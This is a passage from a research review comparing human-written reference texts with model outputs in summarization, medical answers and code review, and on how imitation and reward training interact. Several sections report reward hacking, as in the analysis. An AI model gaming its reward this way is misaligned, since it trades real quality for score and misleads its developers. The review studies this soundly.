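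| Summaries | Share rated faithful | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The freelancers closed about 85% of the gap between the references and the model in both faithfulness and relevance, and they scored above the model in coherence. If we treat the faithfulness shares as pass rates on a rubric that requires only faithfulness, the KL divergence needed to always pass would fall from 0.45 nats with the old references to 0.07 with the new ones. Changing the references would then remove most of the conflict between the two training signals without any change to the rubric.

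One of the articles is about a £140,000 handbag. The CNN/Daily Mail reference begins "Rare tote is so exclusive that it can't even be brought in store" and doesn't name the brand, Hermès, until its last sentence. The reference is reasonable as bullet points beside a headline and a photograph, but confusing as a standalone summary. The freelancer's version starts with the brand and explains why experts consider the bag a good investment.

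The old references could also make a good model's summaries worse without any training. When Zhang and colleagues put five XSum references in the prompt as examples, the share of Instruct Davinci's summaries that raters considered faithful fell from 0.97 to 0.77.

Next, six annotators compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was by a freelancer and which was by the model. Longer summaries tend to win such comparisons, so the researchers matched the lengths. The model kept exceeding its word limit, so they asked it for 25 words to get about 50. In the end, the freelancers' summaries averaged 53.2 words and the model's averaged 52.0.

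The annotators preferred the model's and the freelancers' summaries equally often. But their agreement with one another was only 0.07, barely above chance, and individual annotators consistently favored one or the other. The model copied much more from the article; its copied stretches averaged about 12 words, compared with 2 for the freelancers. One annotator had also written summaries for the study, mostly in fresh wording, yet preferred the model's 57% of the time. The tie is therefore partly a matter of taste, and a rubric that rewards or penalizes copying would determine the winner in advance.

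This result narrows what "better than human" means for these datasets. The model was better than the stored references, but only about as good as a freelancer with 15 minutes. A news editor with more time might well do better than the freelancers.

### Two opposite verdicts on summarization

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) concluded in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* that most conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks, with 50 examples each: summarizing single news articles, groups of articles, dialogues and program code, and summarizing English articles in Chinese. Two graduate students per task compared the summaries in pairs, and overall they favored the language models' summaries over the human ones in every task.

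However, most of those human summaries were not written for the test. Pu and colleagues gathered them by the same methods as existing datasets, using recent web pages so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. The Chinese references were the English ones run through Google Translate and then corrected by a graduate student. The result therefore supports the claim that models write better summaries than the usual human references, but not the broader claim that models summarize better than people.

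Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with much newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. They used five datasets:

- Chinese web novels with synopses by human editors
- scientific papers with news articles about them
- groups of news articles about one event
- recorded research talks with the abstracts of the papers
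- European Union laws with official summaries in 24 languages

For 1,820 documents, three crowd workers each read the source and six unlabeled summaries, one written by a person and five by the models. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. Depending on the model, the human summary ranked higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons. When the five models judged the summaries, excluding each model's judgments of its own, the human summaries won 70% to 95% of comparisons.

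The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for coherence. The same human reference could therefore pass a rubric about accuracy and coverage but fail one about coherence. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so a preference for long answers can't explain their higher scores for informativeness and faithfulness.

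Those references came with the datasets. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues paid 81 crowd workers to write 120 new summaries, 24 per dataset, following the same detailed instructions the models received. The workers had up to two hours per summary and could consult reference works, but not AI tools.

| Average human lead over the models, in points | Dataset references | New summaries |
|---|---|---|
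| Informativeness | +0.38 | +0.44 |
| Faithfulness | +0.34 | +0.39 |
| Coherence | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| Conciseness | −0.05 | −0.02 |

The human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets with the new summaries. Liu et al. suggest that the models had seen the published references during training, which hid part of the human advantage. This is unconvincing because the old and new summaries covered the same documents, so a model that had memorized an old reference would benefit equally in both comparisons. A simpler explanation is that the new human summaries were slightly better than the old ones.

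If so, writing for the purpose added about 0.06 points here, compared with about 0.8 points for coherence and relevance in the freelance study. The smaller gain makes sense because an official summary of a law or a researcher's abstract is already meant to stand in for a longer text, so commissioning another summary has less to add. The crowd workers' success also suggests that people can meet demanding written criteria for a summary when they know them.

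### Facts from outside the source

Part of the case against human summaries rests on counts of invented facts. Pu and colleagues had annotators mark statements that the source didn't support, and the annotators found 151 in the human summaries and 43 in GPT-4's. Pu and colleagues also reported what share of these errors added information absent from the source rather than contradicting it. Applying those shares to the counts gives roughly the following totals.

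| Type of error | Human summaries | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Added information | 107 | 17 |
| Contradicted the source | 44 | 26 |

About five sixths of the difference comes from added information, which may be true. Suppose a journalist summarizes a paper about a protein and mentions that a common blood pressure drug acts on it. If the paper never mentions the drug, a checker who has only the paper must mark the sentence as unsupported, even though it may be the most helpful one in the summary. The checker would give the same mark to a sentence about a drug that a model made up.

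Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by checking facts with and without web search. With only the source document as evidence, 68.9% of the claims in the human news articles about scientific papers were supported, compared with an average of 74.1% for the models. On the other four datasets, the human summaries were ahead by about 6 percentage points. When the checking software could also search the web, the human summaries led on the scientific papers too.

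The human references checked by web search are published news articles, so a search for one of their claims could find the article itself, or a copy, and the claim would count as supported. The source-only results for the other four datasets don't have this weakness, so they are better evidence that the human summaries were more accurate.

A developer may still want a rubric that allows only facts from the source, because a model that imitates such additions, like one trained on the XSum references, may learn to guess. A low human score on that criterion wouldn't show that the writers were careless with facts.

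### Why the summarization studies disagree

The models can't explain why people lost in 2023 and won in 2026, because the later models were much stronger.

| | Pu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | Gathered like existing datasets | Written by freelancers | Dataset references, plus 120 new summaries |
| Sources | News, dialogue and code | Single news articles | Novels, papers, talks, laws and groups of articles |
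| Raters' task | Choose the better of two | Choose the better of two, or call a tie | Rate four qualities, then rank six summaries |
| Result | Models won | Tie | People won |

Both of the older studies included short news articles, so the quality of the human text probably explains much of the difference between them. It can't explain the rest, because freelancers who wrote specifically for the comparison only tied with a far weaker model.

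Source length is a plausible explanation. When Liu and colleagues divided the scientific papers into thirds by length, humans led the models in informativeness by 0.18 points on the shortest third and 0.54 on the longest. The models' small advantage in coherence also became a human advantage on the longer papers. A 50-word summary of one news story gives a skilled writer little room to do better than a model that copies the right sentences.

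The question put to the raters also matters. Someone who has just scored a summary for informativeness and faithfulness is likely to give those qualities more weight in an overall ranking than someone who only picks a favorite. Smooth writing can also hide small mistakes. Liu and colleagues asked the five models to write an abstract of their own paper, and every abstract contained at least one error. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, wrote that the paper used eight linguistic measures when it used seven, an error few readers would notice without checking.

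The raters also differed between the studies. Only 167 of the 787 people who applied to be raters for Liu and colleagues passed a test of agreement with an expert on all four qualities. The test made the ratings more consistent but filtered out people with other tastes, whose disagreement had produced the tie in the freelance study.

Better prompts reduced the human advantage but did not eliminate it. The human summaries won 75% of comparisons on informativeness when the models had a one-sentence instruction, 71% when they had the detailed instructions, and 66% when they had to list the main claims before writing. Some of the human advantage therefore came from weaker prompts, and a model trained on a suitable rubric might do better still.

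### Physicians and the length of their answers

Medicine is a harder test because physicians are highly skilled and other physicians write the rubrics. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in HealthBench tests from September 2024, physicians who wrote answers without help scored lowest, while those who started from a model's draft could improve it. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 on their own outscored the physicians.

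The earlier result suggests that the physicians knew things the drafts had left out, but also left things out themselves when they wrote without a draft. This fits the argument that people find it easier to improve an answer than to write a complete one. The draft may also have helped by showing them how long an answer was supposed to be.

In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician describes a patient with hemophilia whose blood pressure keeps falling after a joint bleed. The HealthBench rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for emergency help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids, and 8 for specific doses of clotting factor. A physician who replied only "Call the rapid response team now" would get 10 points out of 25, or 0.4, even though that might be excellent advice over the telephone.

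OpenAI later built HealthBench Professional, a set of harder clinical tasks, and gave the physicians better conditions. According to the abstract that Wizwand reproduces, a physician in the matching specialty responded to each task, with unlimited time and web access. The best system was ChatGPT for Clinicians, which The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* describes as a free service for verified medical professionals. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, lists its score as 59, compared with 48.1 for the basic GPT-5.4 and 43.7 for the physicians.

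These physicians were skilled, knew the task and had plenty of time, and they still missed more than half of the available points. Poor samples are a much less convincing explanation for low scores here than for news highlights. The choice of tasks shouldn't have favored the models, because OpenAI deliberately included extra examples that its recent models found difficult.

But low scores could also mean that physicians disagree about what belongs in an answer. The abstract mentions specialty, time and web access, but not whether the physicians saw the criteria. A specialist might leave out a point because they thought it would be obvious to a colleague or not worth the reader's time, and both would count as omissions under the rubric.

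Length makes all these comparisons hard to interpret. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), raters scored answers to questions from diabetes counseling based on continuous glucose monitoring. The model's answers averaged 4.37 for overall quality, and those of six clinicians averaged 3.58. The model's answers averaged 211 words, against 73 for the clinicians. The model's answers may have scored higher because they reflected better judgment, because they covered more points, or simply because the raters liked longer answers.

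In *WHBench*, Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) found a similar difference in length on 47 questions about women's health. Four to six clinicians answered each question independently, in an average of 94 words, whereas models typically write 200 to 500. The rubric has 23 criteria, so the average clinician's answer has about four words for each. Some criteria need no words, such as the absence of factual errors, but others require a follow-up plan, alternative diagnoses or attention to the patient's social circumstances.

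The judge in WHBench received the clinicians' answers as references, but we can estimate how a good short answer would score. Suppose it is correct and safe, but gets the lowest mark on the four criteria for completeness and on those for social circumstances, stated uncertainty and support from guidelines. It would lose 38 of the 150 points between the lowest and highest possible scores, which gives it 74.7%. That is below the 80% that Maurya and colleagues require for a "correct" answer, but above the 72.1% average of Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 22 models they tested. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 80% in only 35.5% of its answers. A clinician could therefore fail this rubric on most answers and still score at least as well as the models.

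The extra length can include content a patient may need, such as a follow-up plan, as well as padding. Giving people and models the same word limit, as Zhang and colleagues did for news, is one way to separate them. HealthBench Professional instead deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This discourages very long answers, but a clinician who writes 94 words gets no credit for being brief.

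Another approach is to ask people for fuller answers. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), researchers asked experienced nurses and a primary care doctor what they would include in replies to patients' messages if they had unlimited time. Each theme, such as a backup plan or warning signs, had its own text box. This format is close to a rubric with blanks to fill in, so it should produce references that pass more often, though they show less of what clinicians would write unprompted.

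However, the time wasn't really unlimited. The pay was $50 for ten replies, which the researchers expected to take an hour, or six minutes each.

### Reviewers and ChatGPT on the same code changes

In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) compared what people and a model noticed when reviewing code, not how well they worded it. They started with 739 comments that reviewers had posted on Java and Python projects and removed those that recommended no improvement, such as "thanks!". This left 447 comments on 179 sets of changes. They then asked ChatGPT-4 Turbo to review the same files.

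ChatGPT made the same recommendation as the reviewer in 45 cases (10%). The count rises to 103 (23%) when it includes cases where ChatGPT noticed the same kind of problem in the same place but proposed something else or was vague. ChatGPT also made 1,189 comments that matched nothing the reviewers wrote. Crupi and colleagues examined 292 of these and considered 115 (about 40%) meaningful. Another 86 were generic, 68 were wrong or irrelevant, and the researchers didn't know the projects well enough to judge the remaining 23.

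In one change to Certbot, a program that manages website security certificates, the code was supposed to shorten two lists of domain names but overwrote the first list with the shortened second one. ChatGPT caught the mistake, which the human reviewer had missed. In a change to the data-processing system Apache Flink, a setting had switched from a "time" to a "duration", and the human reviewer asked the developer to rename it to match. ChatGPT made no comment on that change.

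ChatGPT and the human reviewers would therefore each score poorly on a rubric that lists the problems the other found. ChatGPT would cover about 23% of a list drawn from the human comments, even with generous matching, and the reviewers would cover about 18% of a list drawn from ChatGPT's useful comments. The second list would consist of the 101 ChatGPT comments that matched a human comment at least partly, plus about 470 meaningful ones, a number projected from the sample to all 1,189 unmatched comments.

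Neither figure measures overall ability. The researchers judged usefulness as outsiders to the projects, and they counted a meaningful comment about logging as much as one about a serious bug. Every change in the sample had at least one valid human comment, so the study left out changes where the reviewer found nothing but ChatGPT might have found a problem. ChatGPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old. When it received all the changed files and the files they imported, its match rate fell from 10% to 4%, and it approved 56% of the changes without raising any problems. A current model might use the extra context much better.

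The reviewers were doing their normal work, so they may have noticed some of ChatGPT's points and decided they weren't worth a colleague's time. We could treat the missing comments as missed problems only if the reviewers had been asked to list every problem they could find.

Having people edit a model's draft helped the physicians in 2024 and could produce such lists with less effort, but it may not work as well for code. Crupi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 29 professional developers, in which those who started from an AI-generated review concentrated on the places it had flagged and overlooked problems elsewhere. References collected this way could pass a rubric more often but still miss the problems the model missed.

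## Training experiments in summarization

Comparing finished summaries can show that a dataset's references are weak, but it takes training experiments to show what a model learns from them. In the main experiments on summarization, models trained to imitate weak references wrote summaries about as weak as the references, while models trained on a reward wrote summaries much better than the references. Training on a reward also had side effects, mostly on length and detail.

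### The Reddit experiment of 2020

Much of the later work builds on the 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues. Even its largest reward-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" used 123,169 Reddit posts, filtered from about 3 million that came with a TL;DR. The filtering removed duplicates, posts from forums that outsiders would struggle to follow, and posts whose TL;DR was shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48. The remaining references were somewhat better than the raw Reddit data. A reward model trained later scored the discarded TL;DRs about 0.5 lower on average than the ones kept, which makes them roughly 1.6 times less likely to win a comparison.

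Models of several sizes then learned to imitate the TL;DRs. The reward model was a copy of an imitation model, modified to output a single number r. It learned from 64,832 choices that hired labelers made between two summaries, some by Reddit users and the rest by various models. For each pair it minimized

loss = log(1 + e^(−d)), with d = r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, rejected summary)

Finally, reinforcement learning maximized this reward minus the KL penalty, with β = 0.05. This step needs posts but no reference summaries, so it could use a larger set of 287,790 posts, including many whose TL;DRs had failed the filter.

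Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the reward to the human references in 61% of comparisons. The figure was 43% for an imitation model ten times as large and about 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the reward. The reward-trained models had learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowers their figures by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the larger model and about 56% for the smaller one.

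The labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. If a perfect 7 counts as a pass, the references passed 23% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model 20%, and the reward-trained model of the same size 45%. Imitation therefore gave the model roughly the references' own pass rate, as the theory predicts. The smallest KL divergence that could raise a pass rate from 20% to 45% is only 0.16 nats, but the final policy had moved 14 nats from its starting model. Most of that movement must have gone into other changes, since the reward was a graded score and had no special bonus for perfect summaries. (The comparison is rough because the labelers saw each model's most likely summary, not a random sample.)

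The experiment doesn't prove that the type of training caused the improvement. The reward-trained models benefited from thousands of hours of labelers' judgments, whereas the imitation models had only what Reddit users had written for their own reasons. A fair test would have had labelers spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such a test would have been too expensive.

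### What a reward of zero means

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the loss. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the rewards so that the references had a mean reward of 0. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced the experiment with openly available models. They scored every reference in the imitation dataset and built the mean into the reward model as a constant.

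A positive reward means the reward model rates a summary above the average reference. Rewards are in log-odds, so a summary at +1 should beat a reference at 0 with odds of e to 1, or 73% of the time.

The reference for a particular post can be far from average, though. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a 22-year-old with a girlfriend of five years has developed feelings for a friend. The human reference begins "long relationship; fell in love with an other person" and scores −1.66. A small imitation model's summary scores −3.42, and a reward-trained model's fuller summary scores 2.87. The gap of 4.53 between the fuller summary and the reference implies that the fuller summary should win 99% of the time. This looks overconfident, because the fuller summary leaves out that the poster has already told the girlfriend, which the reference covers in two words ("admitted it").

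Setting the references' mean reward to zero shifts the reward of every summary equally, so the ideal policy stays the same and the references don't become a target. The zero point matters only when training also uses a fixed reward that doesn't shift with the others. Huang and colleagues, for example, give a reward of −1 to any summary that reaches the length limit without ending. On this post, such a summary would get a higher reward than the human reference above, which scored −1.66.

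### Pushing the reward too far

Stiennon and colleagues tested the effects of optimizing against an earlier version of their reward model. They trained a series of policies with different penalties for diverging from the starting model, and one policy reached a KL divergence of 250 nats. Labelers liked the summaries more after light optimization. With further optimization, the predicted preference kept rising but the labelers' actual preference fell, until higher rewards corresponded to worse summaries.

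Even the final reward models had flaws that a policy could exploit. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, the smaller model usually scored a reference summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end.

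Huang and colleagues saw a more obvious failure in two runs with 1-billion-parameter models. These runs drifted about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The policies had begun running words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme". The two runs still had higher totals of reward minus penalty, so they would have looked successful from the training statistics alone. Weak reward models probably contributed, since the 1-billion-parameter ones agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

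KL divergence alone is not a reliable warning sign. Stiennon and colleagues also sampled up to 2,048 summaries from an imitation model and kept the one with the highest reward. Picking the best of 512 moves the output only 5.2 nats from the imitation model. At the same average reward, labelers found summaries chosen this way about as good as those from reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning had moved the output further.

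Closeness to the references would also have been a poor guide to quality. Between two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model, labelers preferred the one that an imitation model rated more probable about 54% of the time. For two summaries from the reward-trained model, this fell to 47% or 48%. The larger reward model still matched the labelers' choices on 62% of those pairs, about as often as labelers matched one another. So once a policy writes better summaries than the references, the imitation signal is useless for telling its better ones from its worse ones.

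### A news summary that anyone could copy

Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit over CNN/Daily Mail partly because a very simple method does so well on the news data. Their labelers rated several kinds of news summary from 1 to 7.

| Summary | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, trained on the references | 316 | 5.92 |
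| Human reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7B model, trained on the references | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7B model, trained on the Reddit reward | 175 | 5.25 |

An article's first three sentences score higher than the reference summaries partly because they are longer. A regression estimates that they would score 5.68 at the references' length, still slightly higher than the references. A model that imitated the references perfectly would therefore do no better than a program that copies those three sentences.

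The researchers suspected a mistake and read 143 of the comparisons. In 20, the article's opening had scored at least three points higher than the reference, and the labelers' reasons made sense. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because the publisher had written them for readers who had already seen the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article.

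These bad cases account for much of the gap. Removing them would raise the references' relative score by about 0.5, enough to put them ahead at equal length. The correction isn't quite fair, because it keeps the seven cases where the reference won by a similar margin. Still, it suggests that the typical reference is decent and that a minority of very poor ones lowers the average. Filtering should help most in that situation.

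### Rewarding consistency when the references lack it

XSum is a cleaner test of the conflict because many of its references fail the criterion that researchers later rewarded. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) first trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model to imitate the references. They then rewarded each summary it wrote with the logarithm of the probability, estimated by a separate classifier, that the article supports the whole summary.

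The training objective gave the KL penalty a weight of α and the reward a weight of 1 − α. At the exact optimum, the policy multiplies each summary's original probability by p^((1 − α)/α), where p is the probability that the summary is supported, and then rescales. At α = 0.1 the exponent is 9, so a summary with a 50% chance of being supported becomes 512 times rarer relative to one that is certainly supported. At α = 0.2 the exponent is 4 and the factor is 16.

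They also used the same classifier to try two simpler remedies: imitating only the references that passed, and labeling every reference as supported or not and then asking for a supported summary. Human raters checked several of the systems on 100 articles, with three raters per summary.

| Summaries | Supported, by classifier | Supported, by raters | Salient, by raters | ROUGE-1 | Length in tokens |
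|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 60% (training set) | 23.6% | 62.6% | – | – |
| Imitation | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Imitation of passing references | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Imitation with labels | 71.6% | – | – | 45.2 | 20.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 41.8 | 17.7 |

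Imitation again produced summaries that passed about as often as the references, whether the classifier or the raters judged them. Filtering helped little, apparently because the classifier was more lenient than the raters. In the table, it accepted 60% of the references, while the raters accepted only 23.6%. Even if the classifier kept every reference that the raters would accept, only about 39% of the filtered set would meet the raters' standard.

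Reinforcement learning improved the model much more than filtering did with the same classifier. The model and articles were also the same, so this is good evidence that the difference came from how the classifier's signal was used in training. However, the filter used only a yes or no, while the reward also distinguished a narrow pass from a clear one.

The policy with the weaker penalty also became less similar to the references, with ROUGE-1 falling from 45.3 to 41.8, but the raters found its summaries more salient and more than twice as likely to be supported. A developer who judged the policy by ROUGE alone would have thought training had made it worse.

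The policy's summaries were 18% shorter, and some of the gain came from omitting details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed during training with the stronger penalty. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, such as two people having been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter". In 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as astronauts having "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". The raters' salience scores suggest that most of the lost details weren't essential. A much smaller T5 model shortened its summaries even more, to half the references' length, which makes errors easier to avoid.

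The classifier also limited what the policy could learn. It accepted 94.7% of the best policy's summaries, while the raters, instructed to reject any slight deviation, accepted only 56.6%. By majority vote, the raters found unsupported content in 39 of the 100 summaries, 28 of which added a name, number, place or job title that the article didn't give. The classifier accepted most of these additions, so training didn't discourage the policy from making them.

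The same method had a very different effect on Reddit posts. The imitation model already passed the classifier's test 94.1% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 99.4%. ROUGE-1 fell only from 36.8 to 36.6, and the average length by about one token. On XSum, where the imitation model passed 63.9% of the time, the same reward made the summaries noticeably less similar to the references. This is expected if imitation and the reward conflict only to the extent that the references fail the classifier's test.

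The Reddit results also show how much the choice of reward matters. Training on people's overall preferences changed the policy considerably without making its summaries noticeably more consistent with the posts. They passed the classifier's test 94.6% of the time, hardly more often than summaries from imitation, and were about ten tokens longer and less similar to the references.

### Giving imitation better targets

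The 2020 experiment did not test whether imitation would do as well with better summaries to copy. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*. They collected 14,000 documents from seven datasets, had 13 models summarize them, and used a large Llama 3 model to grade the summaries on faithfulness (the share of sentences that the document supports), completeness (the share of key facts covered), and conciseness (the share of sentences that match a key fact). They then trained the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in several ways.

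| Training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| Imitating the human references | 0.774 | 0.496 | 0.666 |
| Imitating the best-scoring model summaries | 0.894 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| Preference optimization on the scores | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

Imitating the human references made a capable model's summaries less faithful and less complete, though more concise. The key facts used to measure completeness came from the references themselves, so a measure that favored other content can't explain the drop in completeness.

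Changing only the summaries the model imitated closed about three quarters of the faithfulness gap between imitating the references and preference optimization, and a little under half of the completeness gap. So poor targets explain much of imitation's worse performance, but not all of it. Preference optimization also learned from rejected summaries.

A Llama 3 model graded both the training data and these results, so shared biases could inflate the gains. Grading with GPT-4o produced the same overall pattern. Human raters also agreed that preference optimization helped, with faithfulness rising from 0.902 to 0.980, but they didn't rate the imitation models.

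Rewarding one quality could also lower the score for another. Rewarding only conciseness nearly doubled the conciseness score, from 0.450 to 0.892, but cut completeness from 0.583 to 0.493. Rewarding only completeness slightly reduced faithfulness.

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result for imitation in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate about 22,000 summaries of Reddit posts, each of which annotators had confidently preferred to an alternative. Those summaries had an average reward of 4.14, but the trained model's own summaries averaged only 0.03, down from 0.45 before training. A separate judge model rated the model's summaries more successful than before, but less factual.

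Their own method uses the same examples differently. It trains the model to match each example's reward instead of exceeding it:

new reward = −[r(x, model's summary) − r(x, example)]²

Training a model to match the examples' reward removes the incentive to exploit the reward model, but it doesn't constrain anything else about the summaries. The trained model matched the examples' reward almost exactly (4.17), but its summaries were 138 tokens long, compared with 40 for the examples. When the model was trained to match length as well, it averaged 39 tokens and a reward of 4.23.

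Matching makes sense only if the examples are good. For the post about the five-year relationship, it would give the fuller summary −20.5 because that summary scored 4.53 above the human reference, while a summary as poor as the reference would get 0, the best possible score.

### Newer models that never imitated the references

Many current models can summarize an article without first being trained to imitate a summarization dataset. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) compares models with and without that training. Its method has a model write two similar summaries of each article and keeps the pair only if two automatic measures agree on which is more consistent. Preference optimization then trains the model to favor that summary, without using the reference summaries. The paper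 reports consistency on XSum using a third measure, AlignScore.

| Model | Imitated XSum? | Consistency before → after | ROUGE-L before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | yes | 61.9 → 86.6 | 36.4 → 33.9 |
| GPT-J | yes | 59.7 → 75.8 | 25.0 → 22.3 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | no | 86.1 → 88.7 | 19.2 → 18.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (7B) | no | 82.5 → 83.2 | 14.8 → 14.0 |

Llama's starting score was almost the same as BART's final score, and its summaries looked much less like the references. A model like this has little conflict to resolve between the rubric and the references, because it hasn't been trained to reproduce the references' faults. The models also differ in age, size and earlier training, so the table can't show how much of Llama's better starting score comes from not being trained on XSum.

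Greater consistency had a drawback here too. For 500 documents per dataset, GPT-4o-mini compared summaries from before and after training, considering informativeness and readability as well as consistency. On XSum, it preferred the summaries from after training in only 39% to 51% of comparisons, mainly because the earlier ones had more detail. Raters, by contrast, found the more consistent XSum summaries more salient as well. The results may differ because the raters answered separate yes-or-no questions, while GPT-4o-mini picked an overall winner, which gave extra detail more chance to affect its choice.

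### What has changed since

Some recent rewards measure whether a summary is useful without using a human answer. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarize the past activity of an AI agent. The method hides blocks of the history, reconstructs them from the summary, and has a judge score each reconstruction for precision and recall. The reward is the sum of these two scores, averaged over the hidden blocks, minus λ times the share of the length budget that the summary uses. With four hidden blocks and a λ of 0.5, an extra sentence that raises recall on one block by 0.4 adds 0.1 to the average, so it increases the reward only if it uses less than a fifth of the budget.

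*MaxIM* (2026) argues that a summarizer rewarded only for helping to predict a later result can succeed by inventing plausible text that fits that result. It therefore adds a term that ties each new summary to the information it came from. Rewards for faithfulness have the opposite weakness, since the safest way to be faithful is to copy. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models trained to write long answers from sources exploit such rewards by copying, and that common defenses shift the problem rather than solve it.

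Later papers still use other parts of the 2020 method. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) first trains the model to imitate reference summaries, which gives reinforcement learning a stable starting point. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewards summaries for covering the right topics at the right length, and keeps the KL penalty. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) measures success by how often GPT-4 prefers a model's summary to the original Reddit TL;DR. That standard is low, since a 1.3-billion-parameter model met it in 2020.

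The references can also influence the grades if the judge sees them. *SAW* (2026) has a model grade summaries of Reddit posts with the TL;DR in view, and a summary must include the main conflict and conclusion mentioned in the TL;DR to get a top score for quality. This criterion would penalize the fuller summary above for omitting that the poster had "admitted it", which seems fair. But it would also penalize a good summary for leaving out something the poster shouldn't have included in the TL;DR.

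These experiments leave open whether imitating poor references first harms a model that is later trained on a good reward. Song and colleagues showed that imitation can make a capable model worse, but they didn't then train it on their scores. Roit and colleagues started all their reinforcement learning from imitation, and Ye and colleagues compared different models. A direct test would take two copies of one current model, have only one imitate XSum, and then train both on the same consistency reward for the same number of steps. If the copies ended up equally good, the imitation step would have wasted time but done no other harm.

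## Training experiments in code review

Summarization research lacks a test that trains a model on human references and then on a rubric, but code review research has run the first step. One experiment trained some copies of a model on human comments and others on a stronger model's comments, then scored them all on one rubric. The copies trained on human comments scored far below the original model. The researchers didn't then train those copies on the rubric, so nobody knows whether a good reward would have raised their scores again. Other experiments filtered or rewrote the human comments before training on them, or rewarded a model for the effect its comments had on the code.

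### Human comments and a teacher's reviews as targets

Naik and colleagues' CRScore metric checks a review comment against a list of points about the code change. They followed it with a training method called CRScore++ (2025), which they applied to two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming tasks, using Python changes from the CodeReviewer data.

In the first stage, the Qwen models learn to imitate a teacher model, GPT-4o-mini. The teacher receives warnings from two programs that check each code change. Ruff, a linter, scans the code for known kinds of inefficiency, complexity and security holes. Pyscent looks for code smells, signs of poor design such as overlong functions. The teacher writes a step-by-step analysis and then a short review that draws on the warnings. The Qwen models train on 20,888 of these examples.

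The second stage is preference optimization. For each of 5,000 changes, the model from the first stage wrote 20 candidate reviews. GPT-4o-mini, or an open model trained to copy its scoring, rated them from 1 to 5 for comprehensiveness, conciseness and relevance. Two reviews became a training pair only if their scores differed by at least 2 points.

For comparison, other copies of the Qwen models were trained to imitate the human comments on Python changes. In the final test, GPT-4o-mini listed the topics that a review of each change should cover, then scored every model's review using that list, the code and the tool warnings.

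| Training | 3B: comprehensive | 3B: concise | 3B: relevant | 7B: comprehensive | 7B: concise | 7B: relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
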